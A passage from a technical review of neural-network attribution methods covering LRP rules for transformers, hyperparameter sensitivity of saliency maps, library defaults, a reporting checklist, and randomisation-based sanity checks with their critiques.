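| EfficientNet-B0, Excitation Backprop | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.72 |

Canonisation helped DenseNet most and made little difference to faithfulness on ResNet. On EfficientNet, it worsened both faithfulness and localisation for the composite with α = 2. Pahde and colleagues describe this as the only exception on localisation, but Excitation Backprop also localised worse on EfficientNet with canonisation. Some maps also became less stable under small changes to the input. Canonisation is still worth using because it makes the map independent of how the normalisation is written,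 but it doesn't correct for an unsuitable rule.

Pahde and colleagues then searched for good values of γ on VGG-13. They divided the layers into four groups, tried six values from 0 to 10 for each group, and ran every combination with and without canonisation. This gave 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 configurations of a single rule. The best configuration differed for faithfulness, localisation and sparseness, but all three configurations had a high γ in the earliest layers. Canonisation also changed which γ was best for faithfulness in those layers, so the two choices can't be made separately.

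### Rules for transformers

A transformer's attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It multiplies queries by keys to get attention scores, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. The rules above assume a weighted sum, so they don't directly cover softmax or products of two activations. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives rules for both.

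In a product, the whole result can be attributed to either factor. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor would therefore distribute the relevance twice, so AttnLRP assigns half to each.

Softmax has a different problem: if all N of its inputs are zero, each output is still 1/N, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. AttnLRP assigns that part to a constant. Some earlier versions of LRP assigned all the relevance to the inputs, so an input of zero could receive relevance, and the next step back would divide by almost zero. In an example text about Mount Everest, relevance reached about ±10¹⁵ under such rules, compared with ±4 under AttnLRP.

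Layer normalisation, which transformers use instead of batch normalisation, can make relevance vanish. It divides a token's values by their standard deviation, so doubling all the values leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient × input scores for this step therefore add up to nearly zero. With typical settings, a constant would absorb more than 99.99% of the relevance. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoids this by treating the divisor as fixed, as does AttnLRP. The 2022 method, CP-LRP, also treats the attention weights as fixed, so relevance flows back only through the value vectors.

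Software can apply these rules efficiently by changing how gradients pass through the non-linear steps and then computing gradient × input, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows. The paper also derives AttnLRP's softmax rule directly from gradient × input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same gradient shortcut for forecasting models.

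On next-word prediction with LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 in a test that removes tokens in order of relevance, compared with 7.85 for CP-LRP and 4.05 for Integrated Gradients. The comparison with Integrated Gradients may be somewhat unfair, because Achtibat and colleagues ran it with only 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

AttnLRP doesn't assign relevance to positional encoding, which represents each token's position in a transformer's input. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that this breaks conservation when the network adds position vectors to token embeddings. If a token contributes 3 and its position contributes 1 to a value with relevance 4, the token should get 3 and the position 1, so a map that leaves out the position loses 1. Many recent language models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle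 that depends on position, so Bakish and colleagues also pass relevance to the rotations in every layer.

Their method beat AttnLRP on LLaMA 3-8B by about 3% on one measure for multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.5% for next-word prediction. On the image classifier DeiT, it did better when they removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in half of the comparisons when they removed the most relevant first.

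The gain also depends on how the method combines the scores. It collects positional relevance separately at each layer and keeps only positive values, so the final scores no longer add up to the output. Without this way of collecting relevance, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for LLaMA 2-7B. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the whole procedure works than that conservation is the reason it works.

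You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that AttnLRP's product rule also lacks implementation invariance. Take x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, and an output of 24:

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ × x₂) × x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁ × (x₂ × x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24, so the function gives no reason to favour x₁ or x₃. Treating the product as a single step with three factors would give each input a relevance of 8. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, canonising whole attention blocks, but have not implemented it.

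They also trained a small attention network without softmax and computed its products in two orders. The AttnLRP maps for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention has a softmax between the products, which prevents this regrouping, so the result doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary transformers.

In a second experiment, You et al. removed one token at a time from film reviews and compared the change in BERT's output with the LRP scores. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and only 0.22 for AttnLRP. Yet AttnLRP did slightly better when they removed tokens cumulatively. On long reviews, the correlations were almost equal. So the softmax rule may help or hurt depending on the test.

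*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) presents a method for reducing false statements by models that take images and text. The method still uses a special rule to pass relevance through softmax, and it passes relevance through normalisation unchanged.

### Derived or tuned

Rules tuned on a metric inherit its faults. A search for high localisation will favour rules that highlight objects, and a search using a metric that removes pixels by blurring may favour rules that score well only with blurring. The disagreement between metrics in Pahde and colleagues' search shows that this problem occurs in practice.

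Defenders of architecture-specific rules can reply that the rules are derived from the network's operations. Achtibat and colleagues use Deep Taylor Decomposition, which approximates each operation by a linear function around a reference point. Some of the resulting rules also have support that doesn't depend on any metric, because relevance of 10¹⁵ is plainly a numerical failure, as is a normalisation step that absorbs nearly all the relevance.

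But the derivation leaves choices open. Achtibat and colleagues use the actual input as the reference point for softmax and zero for normalisation, and they let a constant absorb relevance only for softmax. They have reasons for each choice, but the choices don't follow from the framework alone. The framework also allows both sets of scores for the product of three numbers.

The reply is most convincing for language models, where AttnLRP needs no γ and still clearly beat CP-LRP on Achtibat and colleagues' test. For vision transformers, they say users must tune γ to the model and dataset. Nearly all of the improvement on ViT-B-16 came from the gamma rule. Adding it to CP-LRP raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the gamma rule reached 6.19.

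## Changing one setting at a time, and what papers should report

Pahde and colleagues searched for the settings with the best average scores. Someone explaining a single photograph first needs to know whether the map would look different with another random seed or a slightly larger patch. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) studied seven methods, changing one setting at a time.

The methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and Fong and Vedaldi's learned mask. Two of the four classifiers were ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The other two were adversarially robust versions, trained to ignore small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels. This training reduced accuracy to 50.9% for GoogLeNet, against 68.9% for the ordinary version, and to 56.3% for ResNet-50, against 75.6%. Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet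 photographs that all four networks labelled correctly.

They used three measures to compare maps. Rank correlation shows how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and a second measure compares the directions of their edges. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small neighbourhoods. All three equal 1 for identical maps.

### How much the maps changed

The table gives the average SSIM between the map at a reference setting and the maps at the other settings. The values come from the supplement to *SAM*, and each range covers two networks.

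| Setting | Reference and alternatives | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | 0; 1 to 4 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.67–0.71 |
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 50; 100, 200, 500, 800 | 0.64–0.79 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Occlusion, width of square | 29 pixels; 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.62–0.82 | 0.65–0.69 |
| Occlusion, tiny change in width | 53 pixels; 52, 54 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.99 |
| Learned mask, random seed | 0; 1 to 4 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.95–0.96 |

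LIME's maps changed the most, although the seed only decides which superpixels turn grey in each sample. Going from 500 to 1,000 samples also changed them. The edge measure stayed high in both tests, probably because the maps followed the same superpixel borders. Two LIME maps can therefore look alike at a glance but differ in which superpixels they mark as important.

To test occlusion, Bansal and colleagues put a tennis ball on a blank 224-by-224-pixel image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, occluding squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball barely changed the output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square and became larger than the ball. Choosing a suitable square requires knowing the object's size, and in a real photograph the network may not be using the object.

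Changing the width by one pixel barely altered the occlusion maps but did change their localisation scores. The main paper reports that the standard deviation of these scores is about 10% of their mean. The supplement's figures work out to about 25% for the ordinary networks, with a standard deviation of 0.09 for a mean error of 0.35 and 0.12 for a mean error of 0.46.

For ordinary networks, at least, SmoothGrad's pixel scores still change when more than 50 noisy copies are used, although Smilkov and colleagues had seen little difference beyond that number. Changing the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 also altered the maps.

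The blur and smoothness penalties that keep a learned mask from becoming an adversarial input have their own settings. A larger blur radius made the masks for ResNet-50 noisier and more scattered, but made those for its robust version smoother and more compact. The number of optimization steps also mattered. For a photograph of a studio couch, the ordinary network's mask looked stable after 209, 379 and 409 steps, but noisy after 289, 309, 319 and 449. The published default is 300 steps, between the noisy masks at 289 and 309. The robust network's mask settled within about 10 steps. Bansal and colleagues picked this photograph because it showed one of the largest contrasts between the two networks, so the contrast should be smaller for most photographs.

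In the seed test for learned masks, Bansal and colleagues started from random values, as some later users of the method do. Fong and Vedaldi start from a centred circle, so the figures in the table describe a variant of their published method.

Robust networks gave more stable maps in most of these tests, so some of the instability comes from the network and not the explanation method. Occlusion was an exception, since for large changes in the square its maps had an SSIM of 0.82 on ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.69 on the robust version. Even where a robust network gives more stable maps, switching to it would mean explaining a different and less accurate classifier.

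### Sampling error and different questions

More computation removes some of these differences. LIME estimates each superpixel's effect from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates support for a party. If we ignore LIME's weighting and assume that each superpixel is visible in half of the samples, the standard error of its score is roughly

2s / √N

where N is the number of samples and s is the standard deviation of the output due to everything else. Suppose that s is 0.3 and that two superpixels have true effects of 0.03 and 0.02. With 1,000 samples, each score has a standard error of about 0.019, nearly twice the gap between the effects. About 35% of runs would put the two superpixels in the wrong order. Making the gap equal to two standard errors of the difference would take nearly 29,000 samples.

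Similarly, SmoothGrad's map approaches the true average gradient for the chosen noise level as the number of noisy copies grows.

More computation will not make an occlusion map with 29-pixel squares match one with 53-pixel squares. The two maps measure the effects of greying out squares of different sizes, so both can be exactly right. SmoothGrad's noise level, LIME's number of superpixels and the mask's blur radius also change what a map measures. Users should choose these settings to suit what they want to know, or show the map at several values.

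The mask's seed and number of steps are harder to classify. In principle they affect only how well the search works, but gradient descent can reach different solutions, and the mask for the studio couch was still fluctuating after 400 steps. Running the search for longer may not make the masks converge.

When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output and score the same units. The next step is to compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature. The last is to estimate each method's approximation error by running it with a much larger budget. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps is evidence about the methods themselves.

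### What dataset averages hide

Papers usually report a method's average score over many photographs, which can hide large changes in individual explanations. Suppose two maps score 0.9 and 0.5 with one seed, and 0.5 and 0.9 with another. The average is 0.7 both times, though each map's score changed by 0.4.

Averaging over 1,735 photographs cancels nearly all of the seed's effect. If the effects are independent from one photograph to the next, averaging divides their standard deviation by √1,735, or about 42. For LIME on ResNet-50, the localisation error of a single map had an average standard deviation of 0.157 across seeds, so the standard deviation of the dataset average would be only about 0.004.

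Bansal and colleagues ranked settings by how much each changed the dataset's average score. For LIME's insertion score, which tracks the model's output as the highest-scoring pixels are added back to a blank image, the number of superpixels had 130.5 times the effect of the seed. For learned masks, the number of steps had 74 times the effect of the seed, and the blur radius 16.6 times.

These ratios are useful to someone comparing methods across a dataset, but they greatly understate how much the seed matters to a doctor with one X-ray. Changing the number of superpixels probably shifts many scores in the same direction, so its effect remains after averaging, while the effects of the seed mostly cancel out. Papers could avoid the problem by also reporting the average spread per photograph, as Bansal and colleagues do elsewhere in their study.

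### When smoothing makes two networks look alike

The gradient maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 look like noise, while those of the robust version show outlines of objects. The average similarity between the two sets of maps was 0.239.

Bansal and colleagues then applied guided backpropagation to the ordinary network. This method cleans up a gradient map by passing back only positive gradients, and only through units with positive activations. The similarity between the cleaned map and the robust network's plain gradient map rose to 0.377. SmoothGrad also increased the similarity, with larger gains as more noisy copies were used, up to a factor of about 1.4.

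Someone who saw only the cleaned maps might conclude that the ordinary network is as robust as the other one, so it is worth looking at the unsmoothed map as well. But 0.377 is still far from 1, and the increase does not prove that smoothing removed a real difference. Both networks label these photographs correctly and may partly rely on the same regions, which noise could hide in the ordinary network's maps. Smoothness alone may also raise the similarity score. Comparing each cleaned map with the robust network's map of a different photograph would help separate these possibilities.

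### Training the network again

So far the network has stayed fixed. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) sorts differences between explanations by whether the model, the input and the method are the same. When all three are the same, any remaining differences are numerical, such as those from changing LIME's random seed. A network retrained from new random weights counts as a different model, even if it is equally accurate.

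Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. All had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they computed a map from every copy and divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio. If a pixel scores 3 in one network and −1 in another, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the ratio is 0.5.

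| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

For most methods, the variation between networks was larger than what they had in common. In one hand-picked example, a photograph of a golf ball, some networks' gradient maps highlighted areas that barely overlapped. Starting every network from the same weights and varying only the rest of the training raised the gradient's ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so the starting weights cause only part of the variation.

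Grad-CAM does best, partly because its maps have only a few large cells and it sets negative values to zero. Setting negative values to zero at the pixel above turns 3 and −1 into 3 and 0, which raises the ratio from 0.5 to 1 without making the networks agree any more about what matters.

Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging maps over many networks. With 30 networks, the random variation in the average map falls by a factor of about 5.5, enough to bring every ratio in the table to more than 1. Averaging suits a researcher who trains a classifier to learn about tumours and doesn't care about any particular network. It doesn't help someone auditing a deployed classifier, because if that classifier uses the grass around the golf ball, an average over 30 other networks could hide it.

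A method's explanations can therefore vary between networks without the method being unreliable. Woerl and colleagues suggest that SHAP, which assigns credit to features by comparing many combinations of them, may have a low ratio partly because it responds closely to what each network uses.

An experiment can vary only the network. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), a study of how training settings affect medical explanations, computes every explanation for the same 200 patients, using the same method, reference data and preprocessing. For logistic regression, a given model always gets the same SHAP scores, so any change in these scores must come from the model.

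### Scoring training examples

Some methods score training examples instead of parts of an input. They estimate how much each example contributed to an output, which can help find mislabelled data. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested several of these methods on images and text.

The influence function, a widely used method, gives training example z_i this score for a test example z′:

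−∇f(z′)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

Here ∇f(z′) is the gradient of the output with respect to the network's weights, and ∇L(z_i) is the gradient of the training example's loss. H describes the curvature of the total loss, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small regularisation constant that stabilises the inverse.

To evaluate the scores, Wang and colleagues retrained each network 50 times on random subsets of the data. They added up the scores of the examples in each subset and measured the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained networks' outputs. For one version of the influence function, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this correlation.

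λ can matter so much because the inverse gives a direction with curvature c a weight of 1/(c + λ). If c is 1, the change in λ leaves the weight close to 1, but if c is 0.0001, the weight falls from 5,000 to 99. With the smaller λ, directions in which the loss is almost flat can dominate the scores.

The best settings also differed between tasks. Using the network after 5 rounds of training worked best for handwritten digits but did poorly on a set of colour photographs.

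Their most important result is that settings can interact, which is a problem for any study that changes one setting at a time. A method called TRAK saves computation by compressing gradients into fewer dimensions. Its creators were surprised to find that keeping more dimensions could make the scores worse. Wang and colleagues trace this to λ, which is zero by default in TRAK. They found that more dimensions made the scores worse when λ was low, but improved them once λ was tuned. Someone who left λ at its default and varied only the number of dimensions would have wrongly concluded that keeping more dimensions hurts. Bansal and colleagues' results could depend in the same way on the settings they kept fixed.

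Tuning λ by repeated retraining takes too much compute for large models, so Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose it without retraining. They compute a quantity between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as λ outweighs the differences in curvature, and pick the λ at which its average is closest to 0.5. The chosen value generally did much better than λ = 0 and was often close to the best. However, there is no theoretical reason to use 0.5 in particular, and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

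### Defaults in software libraries

Many users never choose these settings and just use a software library's defaults. SmoothGrad is available in Captum, PAIR's *Saliency Library*, the medical imaging library MONAI, InterpretDL and deel-ai's Xplique, and their defaults differ widely. The values in the last column are for a photograph whose pixels run from 0 to 1.

| Library | Noisy copies | Default noise setting | Noise as a share of the pixel range |
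|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| PAIR | 25 | 0.15 | 15% |
| MONAI | 25 | 0.15 × range | 15% |
| InterpretDL | 50 | 0.1 × range | 10% |
| Xplique, from deel-ai | 50 | 0.2 | 20% |

Captum and Xplique set noise in the units of the input, so preprocessing changes how large the noise is relative to the input range. Many image classifiers first divide pixel values by about 0.225, which stretches the range to about 4.4. Captum's noise then falls to about 23% of the range, and Xplique's to less than 5%.

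The libraries also differ in how they combine gradients across noisy copies. InterpretDL averages the gradients with their signs. By default, MONAI squares the gradients, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the number of copies, which can reverse the order of two pixels. Suppose one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, and another has 1 and 1. Ordinary averaging gives them 0 and 1, while MONAI's default gives them 2.12 and 0.71. The pixel with the erratic gradient scores higher under MONAI's default, although SmoothGrad is meant to average such noise away.

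InterpretDL explains the probability by default, while the original SmoothGrad paper explained the logit. Two papers could therefore both report "SmoothGrad with default settings" and differ in the number of copies, the amount of noise, the treatment of signs and which output they explain.

Some papers report their defaults usefully. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) states that it explains the predicted class and uses Captum's all-zero baseline. It also reports cutting the number of Integrated Gradients steps from the default of 50 to 25 to save time. *Feature salience* (2026) mostly refers to "default values", but it names Captum version 0.7.0, so readers can look them up.

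There seems to be no published audit of how often papers report such settings. The closest, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), used a keyword search to look for human evaluation instead, and found some form of it in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%).

### A checklist for one heat map

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that every study using attribution maps should report. The table fills them in for an imagined LIME map of the greyhound photograph, with invented results. The last column shows what a reader could work out if the paper reported only "LIME on ResNet-50, default settings" and the software version.

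| Item | Entry for the imagined map | Recoverable from the short description? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet; probability of "greyhound"; one photograph | network yes, output no |
| 2. Units and display | about 50 superpixels; the ten highest in colour, the rest grey | units yes, display no |
| 3. Baseline | mid-grey | yes |
| 4. Meaning of "absent" | superpixel turns grey; samples near the original count more | yes |
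| 5. Path or sampling design | 1,000 random combinations | yes |
| 6. Mathematical properties | implementation invariance but not completeness | yes, from the method |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | seeds 0 to 4; standard error of each score | sample count yes, the rest no |
| 8. Sanity check | rank correlation of 0.04 with the map for random weights | no |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | deletion score of 0.15 with grey fill; largest change under slight noise 0.2 | no |
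| 10. Known failure modes | grey patches are out-of-distribution; small scores vary with the seed | partly |

Naming the library and its version specifies much of the method, but not which output the user passed in, how the picture was coloured, or whether anyone ran the method twice. Items 8 and 9 require extra experiments, so they are probably the easiest to skip.

Even people who care about reporting can easily forget to describe how they display scores. Item 2 covers whether scores are signed, clipped, smoothed or recoloured, but Sarpong and Commey's own example, an Integrated Gradients map for ResNet-50, lists only "pixel-level attribution" there. The example is otherwise informative, giving the blur radius of the baseline, the 200 integration steps and an integration error below 1%.

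The proposed checklist has gaps. None of its ten items covers the software library or version, although the SmoothGrad defaults show that naming the method isn't enough. The layer used for Grad-CAM and the rules used for LRP appear only in an appendix on families of methods. The checklist covers variation between random samples and stability under small changes to the input, but not results at other reasonable settings. Researchers could complete all ten items for an occlusion map made with a 29-pixel square without showing that a 53-pixel square highlights something else.

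Bansal and colleagues propose making sensitivity to hyperparameters a standard part of evaluating an explanation method. Evaluations would also need to test faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would be perfectly stable without showing what the network relied on.

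## Testing explanations on networks with random weights

A method that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would give the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compute a map for a trained network, erase some or all of what the network has learned, compute the map again and measure how similar the two are.

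### How the tests work

In cascading randomisation, the researchers first replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute a new map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this takes 17 steps, one for each block of layers. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomise a single layer and keep the trained weights everywhere else, which helps show which layers a map depends on.

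In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 8, and train a network until it predicts more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can only do this by memorising the pictures, and it does no better than chance on new ones. If a map reflects what a network has learned about digits, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

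Besides Inception v3, they tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small pictures of clothing. They compared maps using the rank correlation of the scores, with and without their signs. For ImageNet photographs, they also used SSIM and a measure of edge directions. To calibrate these four measures, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs. The average for each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

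| Method | Map after randomising weights | Map after training on shuffled labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | changes substantially | pass |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, with more scattered highlights | pass |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | looks similar, but signs change | digit still visible, but signs change | depends on signs |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | changes, but most of the digit still scores positive | fail |

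Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when they randomised the weights.

One example is an X-ray from a competition to predict children's ages from images of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained Inception v4 and one with completely random weights, so nobody could tell from the maps whether either network had learned anything about bones.

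### Why the maps look like edge detection

Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. To explain this, they derived the gradient for a network with a single convolutional layer, whose outputs pass through a ReLU and are summed.

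A row of six pixels is enough to see the effect. Suppose that the pixels are 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 and 2, and that an untrained filter has the random weights 1 and −2. The filter moves along the row one pair at a time:

| Pair of pixels | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −8 | −8 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the pair of pixels that crosses the edge gives a nonzero output after the ReLU. The gradient is therefore 1 and −2 for the two pixels at the edge and 0 for all others. A filter with other random weights might not respond to this edge, but a layer has many filters, and the set of active units changes mainly where the brightness changes.

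In a deep network, the plain gradient adds up many positive and negative paths that partly cancel, so random weights near the output scramble it. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive gradients, which prevents much of this cancelling and probably leaves the outlines from the lower layers visible. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image and, under certain conditions, gives the same result for random weights.

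### Signs and shared zeros

Integrated Gradients can pass or fail this test depending on whether researchers keep the signs of its scores or take absolute values. For a linear model with weights w and a baseline of zero, the score of pixel i is w_i × x_i. (Adebayo and colleagues give half this value because of an error in the integral.) If the weights are random, the signs of the scores are random too, but the scores of bright pixels still tend to be large in magnitude, so the object in the image remains visible in a map of absolute values.

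This was in dispute before the full paper appeared. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps, both by eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the creators of Integrated Gradients, replied in a note that the similarity came from how the workshop paper had compared the maps.

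About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline these pixels score zero for any network. The shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between the absolute values of two maps. If two maps have zeros at the same 80% of pixels and unrelated positive scores everywhere else, their rank correlation is about 0.98. Calibrating against noise would not reveal this, because noise has no shared zeros.

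Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 digits, using only the pixels that were not black. The correlation fell sharply once they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. Multiplying each digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave nearly the same correlation, 0.424, so the remaining similarity comes from multiplying by the input. When they kept the signs and used all the pixels, the correlation fell to 0.0.

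The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues therefore reports correlations for both signed and absolute values. On Inception v3, the signed correlation of Integrated Gradients falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, while the correlation of absolute values stays high. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what readers will see. Readers shown only absolute values cannot see the sign changes that let the method pass, so researchers should test the map in the form they display.

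Dropping the multiplication by the input also helps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) did this for Integrated Gradients and found that the maps changed when the weights were randomized. However, the method loses completeness without the multiplication.

### Other settings of the test

The choice of similarity measure can also change the result. On Inception v3, SSIM stayed about as high for Grad-CAM as for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Someone using only SSIM would have little reason to pass Grad-CAM and fail the other two.

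SSIM also depends on how researchers scale the maps. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value. In a longer, earlier version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that this value can vary a lot from map to map. If every score in a 224 by 224 map has a magnitude of 1, except for one pixel that scores 100, dividing by the maximum shrinks the other scores to a magnitude of 0.01. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared score, which is about 1.1 here, so the other scores shrink only to about 0.9.

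The order in which layers are randomised also affects the results. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) compared starting at the output with starting at the input. Either way, the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 dropped to chance after the first randomised layer. But the maps changed faster when randomisation started at the input, and the gaps between methods were smaller. Guided backpropagation and one version of LRP seemed almost unaffected by the weights when randomisation started at the output, as in the original test, but were clearly sensitive to them when it started at the input. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

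### When both networks should highlight the same thing

A trained digit classifier should rely on the digit. A random network also responds more to white strokes than to an empty background, so correct maps for the trained and random networks could look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the task therefore confounds the test. They suggest that most ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

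They write the effect of training on the map S for an image x as

Λ(x) = Σ_t (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x)

where M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained one, and the last factor is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses a single natural task. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial tasks for which they know that the trained and random networks should have different maps.

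In the first task, they delete the bottom half of each image in half of the MNIST dataset and train a network to detect whether a digit is complete. In the second, they add a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and train one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reach 99% accuracy. The third task uses pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only the espresso determines the label. A ResNet18 trained on these pairs reaches about 77% accuracy.

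Guided backpropagation did well on all three tasks. Its map for the half-digit network clearly differed from its map for a random network. With the added shapes, it highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. On the photograph pairs, it highlighted only the espresso for the network trained on the pairs, while its maps for a random network and for one not trained on them covered both photographs. The plain gradient gave similar results on the last two tasks.

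Yona and Greenfeld present example maps but no similarity scores, so it is hard to know how consistent the effect is. Even so, a method that ignored the weights could not have produced these maps, which contradicts the strongest claim made in 2018, that some methods are independent of the model. The experiments do not make the X-ray map more useful, because the trained and random networks still gave the same picture. They also show that the test can be weak, because both methods pass it on suitable tasks and the result is then no reason to prefer either.

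### Noise scores well

The published version by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) begins with a conflict between two tests. On ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less under randomisation than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients did. But the ranking reversed when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and tracked the class probability. (Such deletion tests have problems of their own.)

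Several of these researchers helped create LRP, so they too were defending their own method, as Sundararajan and Taly had done. Their main argument is mathematical, though, and anyone can check it. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the covariance cannot be negative, this factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, which is what unrelated noise gives.

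Suppose that a map consists of a pattern with a variance of 1, and that randomising the weights leaves the pattern unchanged. If we ignore C, the factor equals 1, and the method looks insensitive. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to both the original map and the map from the randomised network. The covariance is still 1, but each variance rises to 4, so the factor drops to 2/8, or 0.25. The method now seems much more sensitive to the weights, although we only made its maps noisier.

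Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and the average squared difference. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain their good scores. The test cannot distinguish this noise from a real response to the weights, so it is unsuitable for ranking explanation methods.

### What survives when the top layers are random

A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. In a photograph of a golf scene, LRP still gave high scores to the ball and flagstick and low scores to the grass.

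Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new logits correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because most of the signal had bypassed the random layer.

They also prove that large activations tend to keep their influence. In one example, a neuron has 10 large inputs and 10 small ones, every large input is at least 10 times any small one, and the weights are random with a mean of zero. If the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the chance that the small ones match or exceed it is at most about 3%. With 90 small inputs, the chance is at most about 9%. A region that strongly activates the last trained layer will therefore usually still matter after all the layers above that one are randomized.

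The theorem covers a single neuron, and Binder and colleagues use example maps to suggest that its result extends to whole networks. The theorem also requires some trained layers to remain. Neither it nor the point about unresponsive lower layers justifies the X-ray maps, because that network was completely random.

### The Smooth and Efficient versions

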